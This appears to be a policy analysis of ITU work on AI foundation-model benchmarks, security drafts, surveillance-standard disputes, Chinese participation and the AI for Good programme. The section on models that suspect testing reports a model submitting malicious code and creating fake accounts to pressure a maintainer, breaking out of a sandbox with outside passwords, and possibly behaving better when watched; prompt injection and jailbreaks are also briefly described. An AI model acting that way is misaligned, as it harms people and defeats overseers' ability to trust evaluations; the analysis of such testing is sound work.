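None of the headings in F.748.44 concerns dangerous capabilities, deception or loss of control. Reliability and robustness come closest to safety, since a hospital would want a model that gives consistent answers and handles badly worded questions. But the benchmark counts more ability as a better result, so a model that could help design a nerve agent might score very well on knowledge and reasoning. A test for dangerous capabilities has to count some kinds of ability as a warning.

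Neither the headings nor the official summary of F.748.44 mentions a pass mark. According to the summary, the purpose is to compare models fairly, which should help companies improve their products and help customers choose among them. An earlier summary, in ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024), also called for evaluation "at the society level" to understand the models' potential risks. The approved summary leaves this out.

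F.748.77 has more to do with safety. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* (2026) lists the standard's six dimensions as functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability. These are meant to capture, among other things, how well a model withstands hostile inputs and whether it can operate safely in practice. An evaluator defines the assessment's purpose, prepares the test environment and data, tests the model, analyses the results and may then publish them. The testing tools should give consistent results and not favour particular models, and their measures should be disclosed.

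Much of this advice would improve a safety test. But it describes how to organise an assessment, so two evaluators could follow it and still disagree about how secure a model must be. Publishing results also appears to be optional, so a developer could follow the procedure and keep a bad result to itself.

The first plan for F.748.77 was again more ambitious. According to ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2023), the Recommendation would clearly describe "emergence" and "homogenization". Emergence usually means that a model develops abilities nobody specifically designed. Homogenization means that many products depend on the same few models, and so share their faults. Emergence makes testing harder, because a tester may not think to look for an unexpected ability. ITU's summary of the approved text doesn't mention emergence or homogenization.

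A related ITU Recommendation, *Requirements and evaluation methods of artificial intelligence agents* (2025), tests agents on perception, planning, memory and execution, the skills an agent needs to finish a task. None of its headings covers whether the agent stays within the limits its operator set, which the American guidance on "control incidents" addresses.

The ITU's cybersecurity group, Study Group 17, has done more work on harm. In June 2026 it "determined" two drafts, ITU's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2026) and ITU's *Security Guidelines for Generative Artificial Intelligence Application Service* (2026). Determination starts the ITU's slow approval procedure, whereas the two foundation-model Recommendations went through the fast procedure. This fits the expectation that the ITU can approve comparisons of ability quickly but will find it harder to approve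 anything that looks like a restriction.

The ITU summary of the guidelines for generative AI services lists dangers such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, and jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts to get around the model's safeguards. These are easier to test for than deception because a laboratory can run 1,000 known attacks, count how many succeed, and set a pass mark. But a model that resists all the known attacks may still be vulnerable to a new one.

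For this reason, a separate draft on evaluating AI security promises too much. ITU describes it as offering "conclusive evidence" from tests of a system's data, model and environment. A closely related ITU project for a technical report acknowledges that there are no unified standards for assessing AI security. ITU's Study Group 17 has since begun work on *Guidelines of security benchmark for foundation models* (2025) and *Security evaluation methods for artificial intelligence agent* (2026), the second of which is planned as a technical report rather than a Recommendation.

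### The testing system and the problem of secret questions

Some of the ITU's members want to turn F.748.44 into a working service. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, an international initiative led by a Chinese state-backed research academy began developing a testing system based on it. Stokel-Walker reported that the system's supporters call it global public infrastructure for evaluating AI.

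Such a system could help countries that have no AI safety institute. A ministry choosing a model for its tax office, for example, could compare how the candidates perform under the same conditions. *Benchmarks and AI Testing* (2026), from the RCC, a regional telecoms organisation that includes Russia, describes a Central Asian "sandbox" for benchmarking AI. RCC members presented the sandbox at an ITU workshop during the summit. One of the workshop's main subjects was using benchmarks and monitoring to catch models whose performance declines. Such checks are useful to a telecoms operator, but a model can keep performing well and still be dangerous.

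A public testing system also has to protect its questions. A model can score well simply because it was trained on text that included the questions and answers. NIST therefore launched a programme in July 2026 that tests models on hidden data. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* explains that outside experts can contribute questions, and that developers get their scores while NIST keeps the data out of training.

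Keeping test questions secret is awkward for the ITU, which publishes most of its Recommendations free of charge. It could publish only the method, but somebody would have to hold the questions. American developers might not trust a Chinese institute with them, and Chinese developers might not trust NIST.

DualChem, a recent American benchmark, is much closer to what a safety test would need. Scale AI developed it with NIST's centre for testing advanced models and released it in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses, and are meant to measure how much a model helps a person and where its safeguards fall short. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, they were generally about 50 per cent accurate, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Models answered most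 of the questions even when they recognised them as potentially harmful.

DualChem measures something that F.748.44 has no heading for, but the reported results do not include a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. Such a score would depend on how much a novice could do with the answers, how easily the novice could get the same help elsewhere, and how much risk a government was willing to accept. Chemists can help answer the first two questions, but the third is political, and a technical committee has no special authority to answer it.

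China also seems to want more than a comparison of abilities. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that Chinese authorities had begun to build a separate safety benchmark for AI models because of concerns such as data leaks and false answers. China's industry ministry had helped propose F.748.44 two years earlier.

ISO and the IEC are also working on tests. Singapore has proposed a standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Singaporean agencies presented it as a world first (Ler, 2026, *Singapore proposes world's first international standard for GenAI testing*). F.748.44's backers had already described theirs as the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, but the Singaporean proposal also covers red teaming. The proposed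 standard could be useful for safety because red teamers look for failures that a fixed list of questions would miss.

### How long the drafts took

The ITU's final approval of its two Recommendations was quick. Most of the delay came earlier:

| | F.748.44 (benchmark) | F.748.77 (general framework) |
|---|---|---|
| Members propose the work | 1 April 2024 | 27 June 2023 |
| Study group consents to the draft | 24 January 2025 | 17 October 2025 |
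| Approval | 16 March 2025 | 14 December 2025 |
| Days from consent to approval | 51 | 58 |
| Days from proposal to approval | 349 | 901 |

The proposal dates come from ITU's *Proposed new work item on Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2024) and *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2023), and the consent and approval dates come from the ITU records for F.748.44 and F.748.77. The final stage took about 15 per cent of the total time for the benchmark and 6 per cent for the framework, so a faster approval procedure would have saved very little time. The framework was approved nine months after the benchmark it might have been expected to guide, and the ITU took another three months to publish it.

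F.748.44 took less than a year, well under the 18 to 36 months that Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave for an ISO standard. But F.748.77 took almost two and a half years, which is a long time in AI.

The Remote Labor Index shows how much can change in less than half that time. Researchers give AI agents freelance projects, such as design work, that a client paid a professional to do, and count how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the test, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. Thirteen months later, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

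The index measures commercially useful work, not danger. A text on how to run a test also need not go out of date as fast as the models do, and some thresholds may remain useful as models improve. If a standard in 2025 had required extra safety checks for any agent that scored above 10 per cent, it would have applied to no agents at first, but to at least three by November 2026, about when the checks were needed.

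A fixed set of questions ages much worse, because once all the leading models answer nearly everything correctly, their scores no longer show which is more capable or whether a new one has become dangerous. According to a NIST draft, automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks that are easy to check and stable over time (Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Input on Draft AI Benchmark Evaluation Guidance*). They are less suitable for changing situations or for tasks where people work with the model, which is where many of the worst dangers from AI agents would arise.

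### Models that suspect they are being tested

Unlike a modem, which behaves the same way in a laboratory as in an office, an AI model may behave differently in a test because it can often tell from the details of a task that it is being tested. When the UK's AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of its aims and conduct) in 96 per cent of cases, according to the institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

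The model may have considered that it was being tested without changing its behaviour. But if a model does behave better when it suspects a test, the results could be badly misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 per cent of test tasks, it will misbehave in 10 per cent of the remaining 4 per cent, and the tester will see a failure rate of 0.4 per cent, one twenty-fifth of the rate in ordinary tasks.

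The evidence from actual tests is hard to interpret. In July 2026, during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When AISI replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, October 2026). They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

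Anthropic's figures show that, in a deliberately weakened test environment, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the environment in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, November 2026).

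A test can still be useful when the model suspects it is being tested. In the replays, AISI also told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, and this did not lower the rate of attacks. The model's bad behaviour did not depend on believing that the situation was fake, so the test revealed a real problem. A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. A standard could treat a failure as a reason to stop a release without treating a pass as proof of safety.

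Standards writers faced a similar problem when Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. The European Union now also requires emissions to be measured on the road. The equivalent for AI would be to monitor models during ordinary use, which would help detect frequent misbehaviour but would be a poor way to discover that a model can help someone make a weapon. Unlike the car engineers, who knew about their software, an AI developer also may not know that its model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

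### The dispute over perplexity

If behaviour is hard to test, a simpler measure of a model's overall ability, such as perplexity, might be a better basis for a rule. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested perplexity as a measure for the company's proposed limits.

To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text one piece at a time and records the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. If the text has *N* pieces with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is:

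(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*N*)

A model that gives every correct piece a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were picking at random from four options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

Perplexity is attractive for a standard because a computer can calculate it with little computation, nobody has to judge the answers, and it changes gradually as models improve. But it has to be defined carefully, because models split text into pieces in different ways. Suppose two models give the same passage a total probability of 2⁻⁴⁰. If one splits the passage into 10 pieces, its perplexity is 2⁴, or 16. If the other splits it into 20, its perplexity is 2², or 4. The second model looks much better, although both predicted the passage equally well. A standards body could solve this easily by specifying the text and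 measuring probability per character instead of per piece.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic raised objections that a better definition would not remove. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at writing software or running a business without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the perplexity limit could therefore keep making its model more capable by shifting effort to reinforcement learning.

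This objection seems serious, because a limit on perplexity would restrict one way of improving a model but leave another, reinforcement learning, open. The limit might make the safety problem worse, since reinforcement learning can teach a model to please whoever grades it. Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, as any limit would apply to it too. But Kaplan published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with other labs on a better measure, so the disagreement is mainly about what to measure.

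Engineers from rival companies working in a standards body could probably agree within months on how to calculate perplexity, but their agreement would not make it a good measure of danger. If the leading labs' own scientists disagree about which property matters, a committee that picked one now would give it more authority than it deserves.

### Standards that need no agreed measure

Defenders of standards bodies can reply that these bodies don't have to wait for a perfect test. According to the ITU's report on its 2025 summit, participants wanted unified standards for testing AI, but agreed to continue discussions as the next step. One group asked for these discussions to focus on security tests for frontier models, the ITU adds. Meanwhile, a committee can write at least three kinds of useful standard without an agreed measure of safety.

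Standards bodies could help by defining a shared vocabulary. Suppose an attacker tricks an AI agent into deleting a customer's files. One company may record this as a loss of control, while another calls it a cyberattack. Their totals will then not be comparable, and a regulator cannot tell whether such events are becoming more common. Agreeing on definitions is ordinary work for the ITU, and it would also make later tests easier to write. The NIST draft similarly advises evaluators to first write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result.

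A standard can also regulate the testing process. It could require a developer to choose its tests and its limit for acceptable results before training ends, to let outsiders repeat the tests, and to explain any decision to release a model that exceeded the limit. An inspector could check this without knowing which test is best. This would go further than the management standard ISO/IEC 42001, because the developer would have to commit to a limit that it could be embarrassed to exceed. A developer could still choose a very generous limit, but regulators and journalists could compare it with other companies' limits.

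Incident reporting may be the most valuable of the three. Incidents happen outside tests, so reports avoid much of the problem of models behaving better when a situation looks like a test. A common format could record which model was involved, what permissions it had, what it did, and how someone noticed. With enough reports, researchers could check whether the tests predict safety. If models with good scores caused as many incidents as models with bad scores, after adjusting for usage, the committee should replace the test.

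Aviation has improved its safety rules through this kind of learning, but it has many flights to learn from and a fairly stable technology. AI models change every few months, so a test may be obsolete before there are enough reports to judge it. Labs may also leave embarrassing events out of their reports. Researchers can't wait for catastrophes to find out whether a test for catastrophic risk works, so they would have to rely on near misses and deliberate experiments, and a government would have to decide how cautious to be before the evidence was complete.

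## Who writes ITU standards and who adopts them

A committee that writes an AI safety test has to choose which dangers to look for and how much risk to accept, and a government that adopts the test accepts those choices. Chinese organisations do a large share of the drafting at the ITU, and critics fear that other governments will adopt the Chinese government's preferences along with the standards. Most of the evidence comes from an earlier dispute over surveillance cameras.

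### The facial recognition draft

In 2019, leaked documents showed that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring and the surveillance of cities and vehicles, according to the Financial Times' *Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*. ZTE makes telecoms equipment, Dahua makes security cameras, and China Telecom is a state-owned phone company.

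Critics complained that the proposals strayed from technical specifications into policy by covering what a system was for and what data it should hold. The facial recognition draft required a database of features such as race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*. *Geopolitics of digital standards* (2021), a study of China's part in standards bodies, describes the uses listed in the draft, including finding suspects, checking identities at hotels and airports, and tracing the movements of people who often appeared in the same part of a shopping mall.

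ITU texts, including those on drones and remote medical care, normally describe how a system will be used, since an engineer can hardly specify a system without knowing what it is for. But a requirement to record skin colour is a political decision, even in a technical document, because it makes it easier to single out an ethnic group.

China Telecom had proposed the work in September 2017 (ITU, *F.FRSReqs*, 2017), so it had been under way for two years before the leak. The draft was heading for the fast approval procedure until March 2020, when the study group moved it to the slow one, according to ITU's *Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017). This meant that a single government could block it. The group debated the draft that summer without reaching consensus (ITU, 2020).

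Before the group's next meeting, in April 2021, 19 European countries and the European Union asked it to abandon the draft, according to ITU's *F.FRAVSReqs* (2021). The UK separately asked the group to delete it. The group stopped work on the draft that month, three and a half years after China Telecom's proposal.

### The surveillance standards that passed

The ITU did approve other standards on surveillance. ITU (2022), the study group's report on its work since 2017, lists 16 new or revised Recommendations on video surveillance. One of them, *Requirements and service description for video surveillance* (ITU, 2019), describes surveillance services in general terms. Others set out designs for "intelligent" surveillance systems and the protocols that link their parts.

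ITU's *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* (2019) comes closest to the abandoned draft. It covers analyzing huge amounts of video and sensor data to search recordings, detect events and predict "status". Its abstract does not mention faces. A city could use such a system to find the cause of a traffic jam, and its police could use it to find out who attended a protest.

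Governments seem to have given these texts much less attention. The study group reported that the first Recommendation it passed by the slow procedure was a later one about distributed ledgers, the technology behind Bitcoin, so the 2019 surveillance texts must have gone through the fast procedure. Any government could have argued that they had policy implications, but the safeguard depends on somebody reading the draft and objecting in time.

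A related draft on vehicle recognition, which shares two editors with the facial recognition draft, was still open in September 2024 and on the fast procedure, according to ITU's *Requirements for vehicle recognition application in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2018).

### Do developing countries adopt ITU standards as policy?

The dispute matters more if governments turn ITU standards into policy. The Financial Times, citing unnamed experts, reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia commonly do so. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights online, told the newspaper that African states tend to go along with China and the ITU because they lack the resources to write their own standards. His explanation is plausible, but it is not an example of a state adopting an ITU standard as policy.

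Other publications repeated the claim in stronger terms. Peterson and Hoffman (2022), in *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, wrote that China's ITU facial recognition standards "have been widely adopted across Africa, Asia, and the Middle East". But the ITU had dropped the facial recognition draft 14 months earlier, so no country could have adopted it as an ITU standard. Some countries may have copied the draft or adopted one of the surveillance texts the ITU did approve, but the claim lists only regions, so readers can't tell which countries to check.

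The evidence that developing countries write ITU surveillance standards into law is therefore weak. A law, licence or public tender that cited one of these Recommendations by number would be much stronger evidence. India's telecoms licence gives ITU standards a legal role, but it lets operators choose standards from other bodies instead.

The evidence that countries buy Chinese surveillance equipment is far better. Uganda bought cameras with facial recognition from Huawei, and Peterson and Hoffman cite an Australian think tank's finding that Huawei had exported its city surveillance and management systems to over 100 places. These sales do not show that the buyers adopted an ITU standard, or that they needed one. Local law can limit what a buyer does with the equipment. Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 cameras in 2017, but the city does not use all their features because French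 law bans real-time facial recognition.

Purchases could still spread a standard without any government deciding to adopt it. A source told the Financial Times that ZTE's smart street lights closely matched a draft ITU standard for street lights. If a city asked for lights that met such a standard, ZTE would have a head start over its competitors. Once the city had installed them, it might have to keep buying compatible parts. *Geopolitics of digital standards* reports the same concern about Chinese infrastructure projects abroad, where the equipment could commit a country to Chinese standards.

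China itself does not adopt international standards automatically. The same study cites a report that only about a third of the national standards issued by China's standards agency drew fully or partly on international ones, even though the government was aiming for 85 per cent alignment.

The argument about resources may be stronger for AI than it was for cameras. A ministry without its own AI experts could easily adopt the ITU's benchmark for foundation models as its test for public purchases. It might reasonably assume that the UN's telecoms agency had covered the main risks, but the benchmark has no heading for dangerous capabilities.

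### Who does the drafting

China's influence at the ITU has grown since the early 2000s. In the 2001 to 2004 study period, American organisations provided 60 of the standardization sector's rapporteurs, who lead the work on a Question, and Chinese organisations provided 3. By 2021, American organisations provided 16 and Chinese organisations 89, according to *Geopolitics of digital standards*. South Korea and Japan also had more rapporteurs than the United States.

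The ITU is unusual in this respect. The same study gives figures for 2021 on who held comparable posts in other standards bodies:

| Body and post | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| ITU standardization sector, rapporteurs | 29% | 5% |
| ISO, committee secretariats | 9% | 13% |
| IEC, committee secretariats | 6% | 14% |
| Internet Engineering Task Force, working group chairs | 3% | 56% |

The American share was low even though the sector had more American member organisations (83) than Chinese ones (76), so joining the ITU evidently matters less than sending people to do the work.

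ITU (2021) lists the 50 most recently numbered of the 105 written contributions to the meeting that ended the facial recognition draft. Chinese organisations wrote or co-wrote 31 of them. Twelve of the 50 concerned the group's surveillance work. Chinese organisations wrote ten of these, and the other two were the European and British requests to stop the facial recognition draft. European governments were prepared to block a surveillance standard, but none of them proposed text for a better one in the listed contributions.

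China cannot dictate the result through these posts and contributions. A rapporteur can shape an early draft and decide what to discuss first, but the study group must still reach consensus. China chaired only two of the sector's 11 study groups in 2021, the same number as Japan.

Critics also accuse Chinese participants of flooding committees with poor proposals. *Geopolitics of digital standards* finds some basis for this, since Chinese incentive schemes can reward people for submitting proposals regardless of quality. But its interviewees said that the quality had improved, and that other countries submitted weak proposals too. The study also notes that Americans once complained about European countries voting as a bloc. It concludes that, overall, China follows the rules and is good at working within them. That seems fair, since forming coalitions and sending large delegations are legal,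 and any other large country could do the same.

Chinese organisations now have a leading part in the ITU's AI work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is behind the new testing system, as Stokel-Walker reported from the 2026 AI for Good summit. One of its researchers was already leading the study group's Question on AI in 2021. Chinese participants also lead a new focus group on embodied AI (AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world). The group's next meeting was to be in Hangzhou.

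Noah Luo of Huawei chaired the study group during the facial recognition dispute and now chairs its successor, Study Group 21, which wrote the foundation-model Recommendations. His vice-chairs come from countries including the UK, India, Japan, Kenya and Brazil (ITU 2026), so the leadership is more international than the work on surveillance was. Another new focus group, on verifying the identity of AI agents, has the support of the French and Korean governments and the French company Thales as well as Huawei and China Mobile.

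### How members resisted "New IP"

Like the facial recognition draft, another Chinese proposal failed. In September 2019, Huawei, two Chinese phone companies and China's industry ministry asked the ITU to consider designing a new kind of network. They called it "New IP", after the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules for addressing and delivering data online.

The proposers argued that the existing internet had problems with performance, structure and security. Their ideas included variable-length addresses, packets carrying instructions for equipment along the route to enforce, and many separate networks joined by gateways. They did not submit a finished standard, and engineers struggled to work out exactly what they wanted to build.

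Opponents raised several objections:

- New IP would not be compatible with the existing internet, so operators would have to replace their equipment or pay for gateways between the two.
- The Internet Engineering Task Force and others were already working on some of the same problems, and engineers could improve the existing protocols.
- Equipment along the route could see which user was doing what, which would make surveillance easier.
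- The proposal asked the ITU to take responsibility for a "top-down design", which critics feared would lead to more government control of the internet.

Huawei denied that the proposal had anything to do with how the internet was governed. It admitted planning a "shut-off protocol" but said the purpose was to let a network under attack ask the attacker's network to stop the traffic. *Geopolitics of digital standards* adds that internet providers can already identify users and cut them off, so New IP would only have made this easier. According to the study, Huawei's most likely aim was a head start in the market.

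Huawei and its allies then asked two study groups to take up related Questions under another name. The groups could not agree to approve them or even to continue the discussion. Some of the ideas reappeared in later proposals, including one in March 2021 for a "polymorphic" network, but New IP itself went no further at the ITU.

Part of the alarm was probably about who had made the proposal. ETSI, a European standards body, was working on a different network design that was also incompatible with the internet, and it attracted far less attention. But governments hold the votes at the ITU, so it was reasonable to worry more about a proposal there that might increase state control. ITU approval would not have guaranteed the proposal's success. OSI had the support of the ITU's standards committee and of many governments, and still lost to the internet.

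*Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2023), by the American technology think tank ITIF, urged the UN's human rights office to concentrate on the ITU as the venue for the most troubling standards proposals, and gave facial recognition and New IP as examples. These proposals show what some members want, but both had already failed, so they are also evidence that the ITU's consensus rules can stop a proposal that enough members notice and dislike.

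A government can use a veto to stop a harmful AI standard, but not to add a missing test to a weak one. If the ITU's benchmark leaves out dangerous capabilities, a government that blocks it gets no benchmark. To get a better one, the government has to send people who will write the missing part and persuade others to accept it.

### Western absence and American policy

Many Western companies that once helped write ITU standards now do less of this work, and Chinese companies have taken their place. *Geopolitics of digital standards* gives BT, AT&T and Siemens as examples of Western companies that cut back. Governments privatised and deregulated their telecoms industries, and companies found that they could write standards faster in private consortia, where like-minded firms did not have to negotiate with governments.

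Arnaud Taddei, who works for the American company Broadcom and chairs the ITU's security study group, also holds Western firms responsible. He complained at the 2026 summit that their executives no longer knew what the ITU was, whereas the Chinese had planned and organised their participation. Taddei has an interest in better attendance at his meetings, but the figures on rapporteurs support his complaint.

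Western companies still take part when a standard is commercially important to them. During the facial recognition dispute, Gary Sullivan of Microsoft was leading the same study group's work on video compression, with colleagues from Intel and a German research institute. A safety standard would give such companies less reason to take part, and frontier developers have mostly stayed away from traditional standards bodies.

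American policy on international AI governance is mixed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House listed the ITU among the international bodies working on AI governance and complained that too many such efforts favoured burdensome regulation or had been influenced by Chinese companies seeking to shape facial recognition standards. Two months later Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Yet the United States has backed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American who has led the ITU since 2023, and the Action Plan called for using American influence in standards bodies to counter authoritarian governments.

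These positions are compatible if the aim is to keep the ITU to technical work and limit China's role in it. But an AI safety standard is hard to keep purely technical, so the United States might oppose a strong one whoever wrote it. If American experts stay away as well, others will write the technical texts too. In 2022, Peterson and Hoffman suggested a more active policy: the United States and its allies would propose their own facial recognition standards at the ITU and subsidise companies to help write them.

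### Missing rights experts and small delegations

More American engineers would not necessarily bring more attention to human rights. Mehwish Ansari of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, said in 2019 that ITU standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". CADE notes that the UN's human rights chief has since published recommendations on how standards bodies should consider human rights.

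Outsiders also find it hard to follow the arguments. The ITU's public website shows who asked the study group to drop the facial recognition draft, but only people with member access can open the document and read why. A rights group that was not at the meeting would have had to rely on leaks or a friendly government.

One suggested remedy is for a standards body's staff to check proposals against criteria such as human rights before work begins. This might have caught the requirement to record skin colour in 2017. But the staff would need the authority to reject a powerful member's proposal. *Geopolitics of digital standards* also warns that the proposer could take it to a body with looser rules. Paying for independent experts to attend seems more practical, and the European Commission already does this for consumer representatives.

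Poorer countries have a similar problem with staff and money. Study Group 21 met for 12 days in July 2026. It sent 46 drafts into the fast approval procedure and four into the slow one, and agreed to start 63 new work items. The texts on AI included criteria for assessing vision models and a framework for making AI agents work together. A ministry that could send only one engineer could not have read all of this carefully, let alone offered alternatives.

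The meeting had 509 participants from 35 countries, compared with 499 from 39 at the group's first meeting in January 2025 (ITU (2025)). More than 150 member states had nobody there. These states can still object to a fast-track draft during the last call, but only if someone at home has time to read it.

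## The record of AI for Good

The ITU's AI for Good summit draws far larger crowds than its study group meetings. In July 2026 the ITU held it in Geneva alongside a UN forum on the information society, and the two events drew a combined total of over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Many politicians and executives know the ITU's work on AI mainly through the summit, but it cannot adopt standards and can only start work that a study group may later turn into a Recommendation.

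### From a summit to a year-round programme

The ITU held the first AI for Good summit in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American non-profit that runs technology competitions. The summit aimed to find practical uses of AI for global problems such as disease and hunger, so the "good" in its name referred more to useful applications than to safety.

AI for Good now runs all year. ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), which the secretary-general wrote for the ITU Council, lists almost daily online talks, contests for start-ups and young robot builders, and an online network with over 55,000 members. More than 50 UN bodies support the programme, and the Swiss government co-convenes the summit.

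An idea from the summit may then go to a focus group, but the ITU's members can drop it at any stage before it becomes a Recommendation.

The newest example is the Focus Group on Agentic AI, which AI for Good announced in July 2026. Its task is to develop ways of identifying AI agents and to ensure that their behaviour stays trustworthy and accountable for as long as they are in use. Identifying agents is the easier part, because websites can enforce it themselves. Nobody has a comparable way to make developers control their agents' behaviour, and the focus group cannot impose one. Study Group 17, the ITU's security group, is already working on identity and trust standards for agents, so it will probably read the focus group's reports.

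The 2026 summit had 14 themes, including health, farming, robotics and standards, according to ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026). AI safety was not one of them, although the policy and standards themes could have covered it. The announced speakers included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about the dangers of advanced AI. ITU also announced over 100 demonstrations.

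### Who pays for it

AI for Good depends heavily on sponsors. ITU's *AI for Good sponsorship brochure 2023* listed packages costing from 5,000 to 200,000 Swiss francs, with benefits such as publicity in a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers. In ITU's *Report on voluntary contributions and sponsorships received in 2025* (2026), the sponsors' entries that name the summit as their purpose add up to about 2.6 million francs.

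The Swiss foreign ministry gave the most, 260,000 francs, followed by the law firm DLA Piper with 250,000. Government ministries and missions together provided only about a tenth of the total. Organisations that the ITU lists under China gave about 29 per cent and those it lists under the United States about 28 per cent, so neither country dominated the funding, although Chinese organisations dominate some of the drafting. Microsoft gave 180,000 francs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta do not appear in the list. Google is absent from the summit entries but gave 786,136 francs for training in AI and robotics.

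The AI for Good summit does not issue Recommendations, so companies cannot buy one by sponsoring it. Sponsorship can buy them attention, and it may affect which subjects and speakers are featured. A company that wants to influence a standard would do better to pay an engineer to attend study group meetings.

The ITU secretariat proposed spending one million francs on 18 consultants and short-term staff for AI for Good in 2026 and 2027, or about 55,600 francs each (*Allocations of savings achieved in 2025 budget implementation*, 2026). Their tasks included publicity, recruiting sponsors and members, maintaining the online network, supporting the summit's sessions on standards and helping developing countries apply standards. None of the tasks was to test AI models or check whether companies were following a standard.

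The money was to come from savings, which the secretariat described as largely one-off. The same proposal would require the secretary-general to report to the Doha conference on how to sustain AI for Good. The ITU was therefore still looking for stable funding for the programme nine years after it began.

### The focus group on AI for health

The ITU's longest attempt to develop a summit's ideas into a standard concerns medicine. In July 2018, two months after the second summit, its multimedia study group set up a focus group with the World Health Organization (WHO) on AI for health. The focus group's chair was Thomas Wiegand, a German engineer who had helped lead the work on the H.264 video format.

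The group's main idea was a common way of testing medical AI. For example, a company might sell software that judges from a photograph whether a mole may be cancerous. A tester would run the software on images kept secret from the company, so that it could not be trained on them, and compare its answers with confirmed diagnoses. Specialists formed separate topic groups for problems such as skin disease, tuberculosis and falls among elderly people.

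Medicine is a good subject for such tests. Doctors can usually determine by biopsy whether a mole was cancerous, but it is hard to establish whether an AI model would have helped a terrorist. Health ministries already listen to the WHO, and most rich countries have regulators that approve medical devices.

The focus group's most prominent result was *Regulatory considerations on artificial intelligence for health*, which the WHO published in October 2023. A working group within the focus group, with members from regulatory agencies, developed it. The publication advises regulators on matters such as documentation, data quality, privacy and checking that software works for its intended use. It is not binding, and it does not set a minimum accuracy for the mole software.

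The focus group finished its work in 2023, and the ITU, the WHO and the UN's intellectual property agency continued it through a Global Initiative on AI for Health. In March 2026, nearly eight years after the focus group started, the ITU still classed this initiative as "pre-standardization". Its report to the Council named no Recommendation from the health work and no regulator that had used the focus group's testing method.

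The WHO publication may have influenced regulators, especially those who helped to write it, though ITU reports rarely record such influence. Any influence probably owed more to the WHO's standing than to the ITU's procedures. The precedent is discouraging for AI safety, because the health group had an influential partner and questions with checkable answers, yet its work produced no standard that the ITU chose to mention. The focus group on AI agents will finish in 2031 if it takes as long as the health group did.

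### Deepfakes and the standards database

A second strand began in 2024, when the ITU, ISO and the IEC started a collaboration on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound. They call it the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration. It covers three techniques that people often confuse:

- A provenance record travels with a file, but anyone who takes a screenshot leaves it behind.
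- A watermark is a signal hidden in the picture or sound itself. It can survive some copying and editing, but a determined forger may be able to remove it.
- A detector looks for traces that AI tends to leave, so it can examine files whose makers never labelled them. It can also accuse a genuine photograph of being fake.

Standards could help these techniques work together. A social network might check a file for a record first, then for a watermark, and use a detector only if it found neither. That requires formats that cameras, editing programs and platforms can all read, and standards bodies are good at this sort of problem.

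By March 2026 the collaboration had released two papers about standards for detecting deepfakes, one on policy and one on technology. ITU calls them initial outputs. They may help a committee decide what to write next, but they are not standards that a company can comply with. China's compulsory labelling standard had been in force since September 2025. The international bodies were always likely to be slower because they have to satisfy many more governments, but companies now have to design their labels for China's rules without an international text to follow.

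The AI Standards Exchange Database, which the ITU shares with other standards bodies, had grown to more than 800 entries by March 2026. Onoe names seven contributing organisations, including the IEEE, the Internet Engineering Task Force, ETSI and the Korean standards body TTA.

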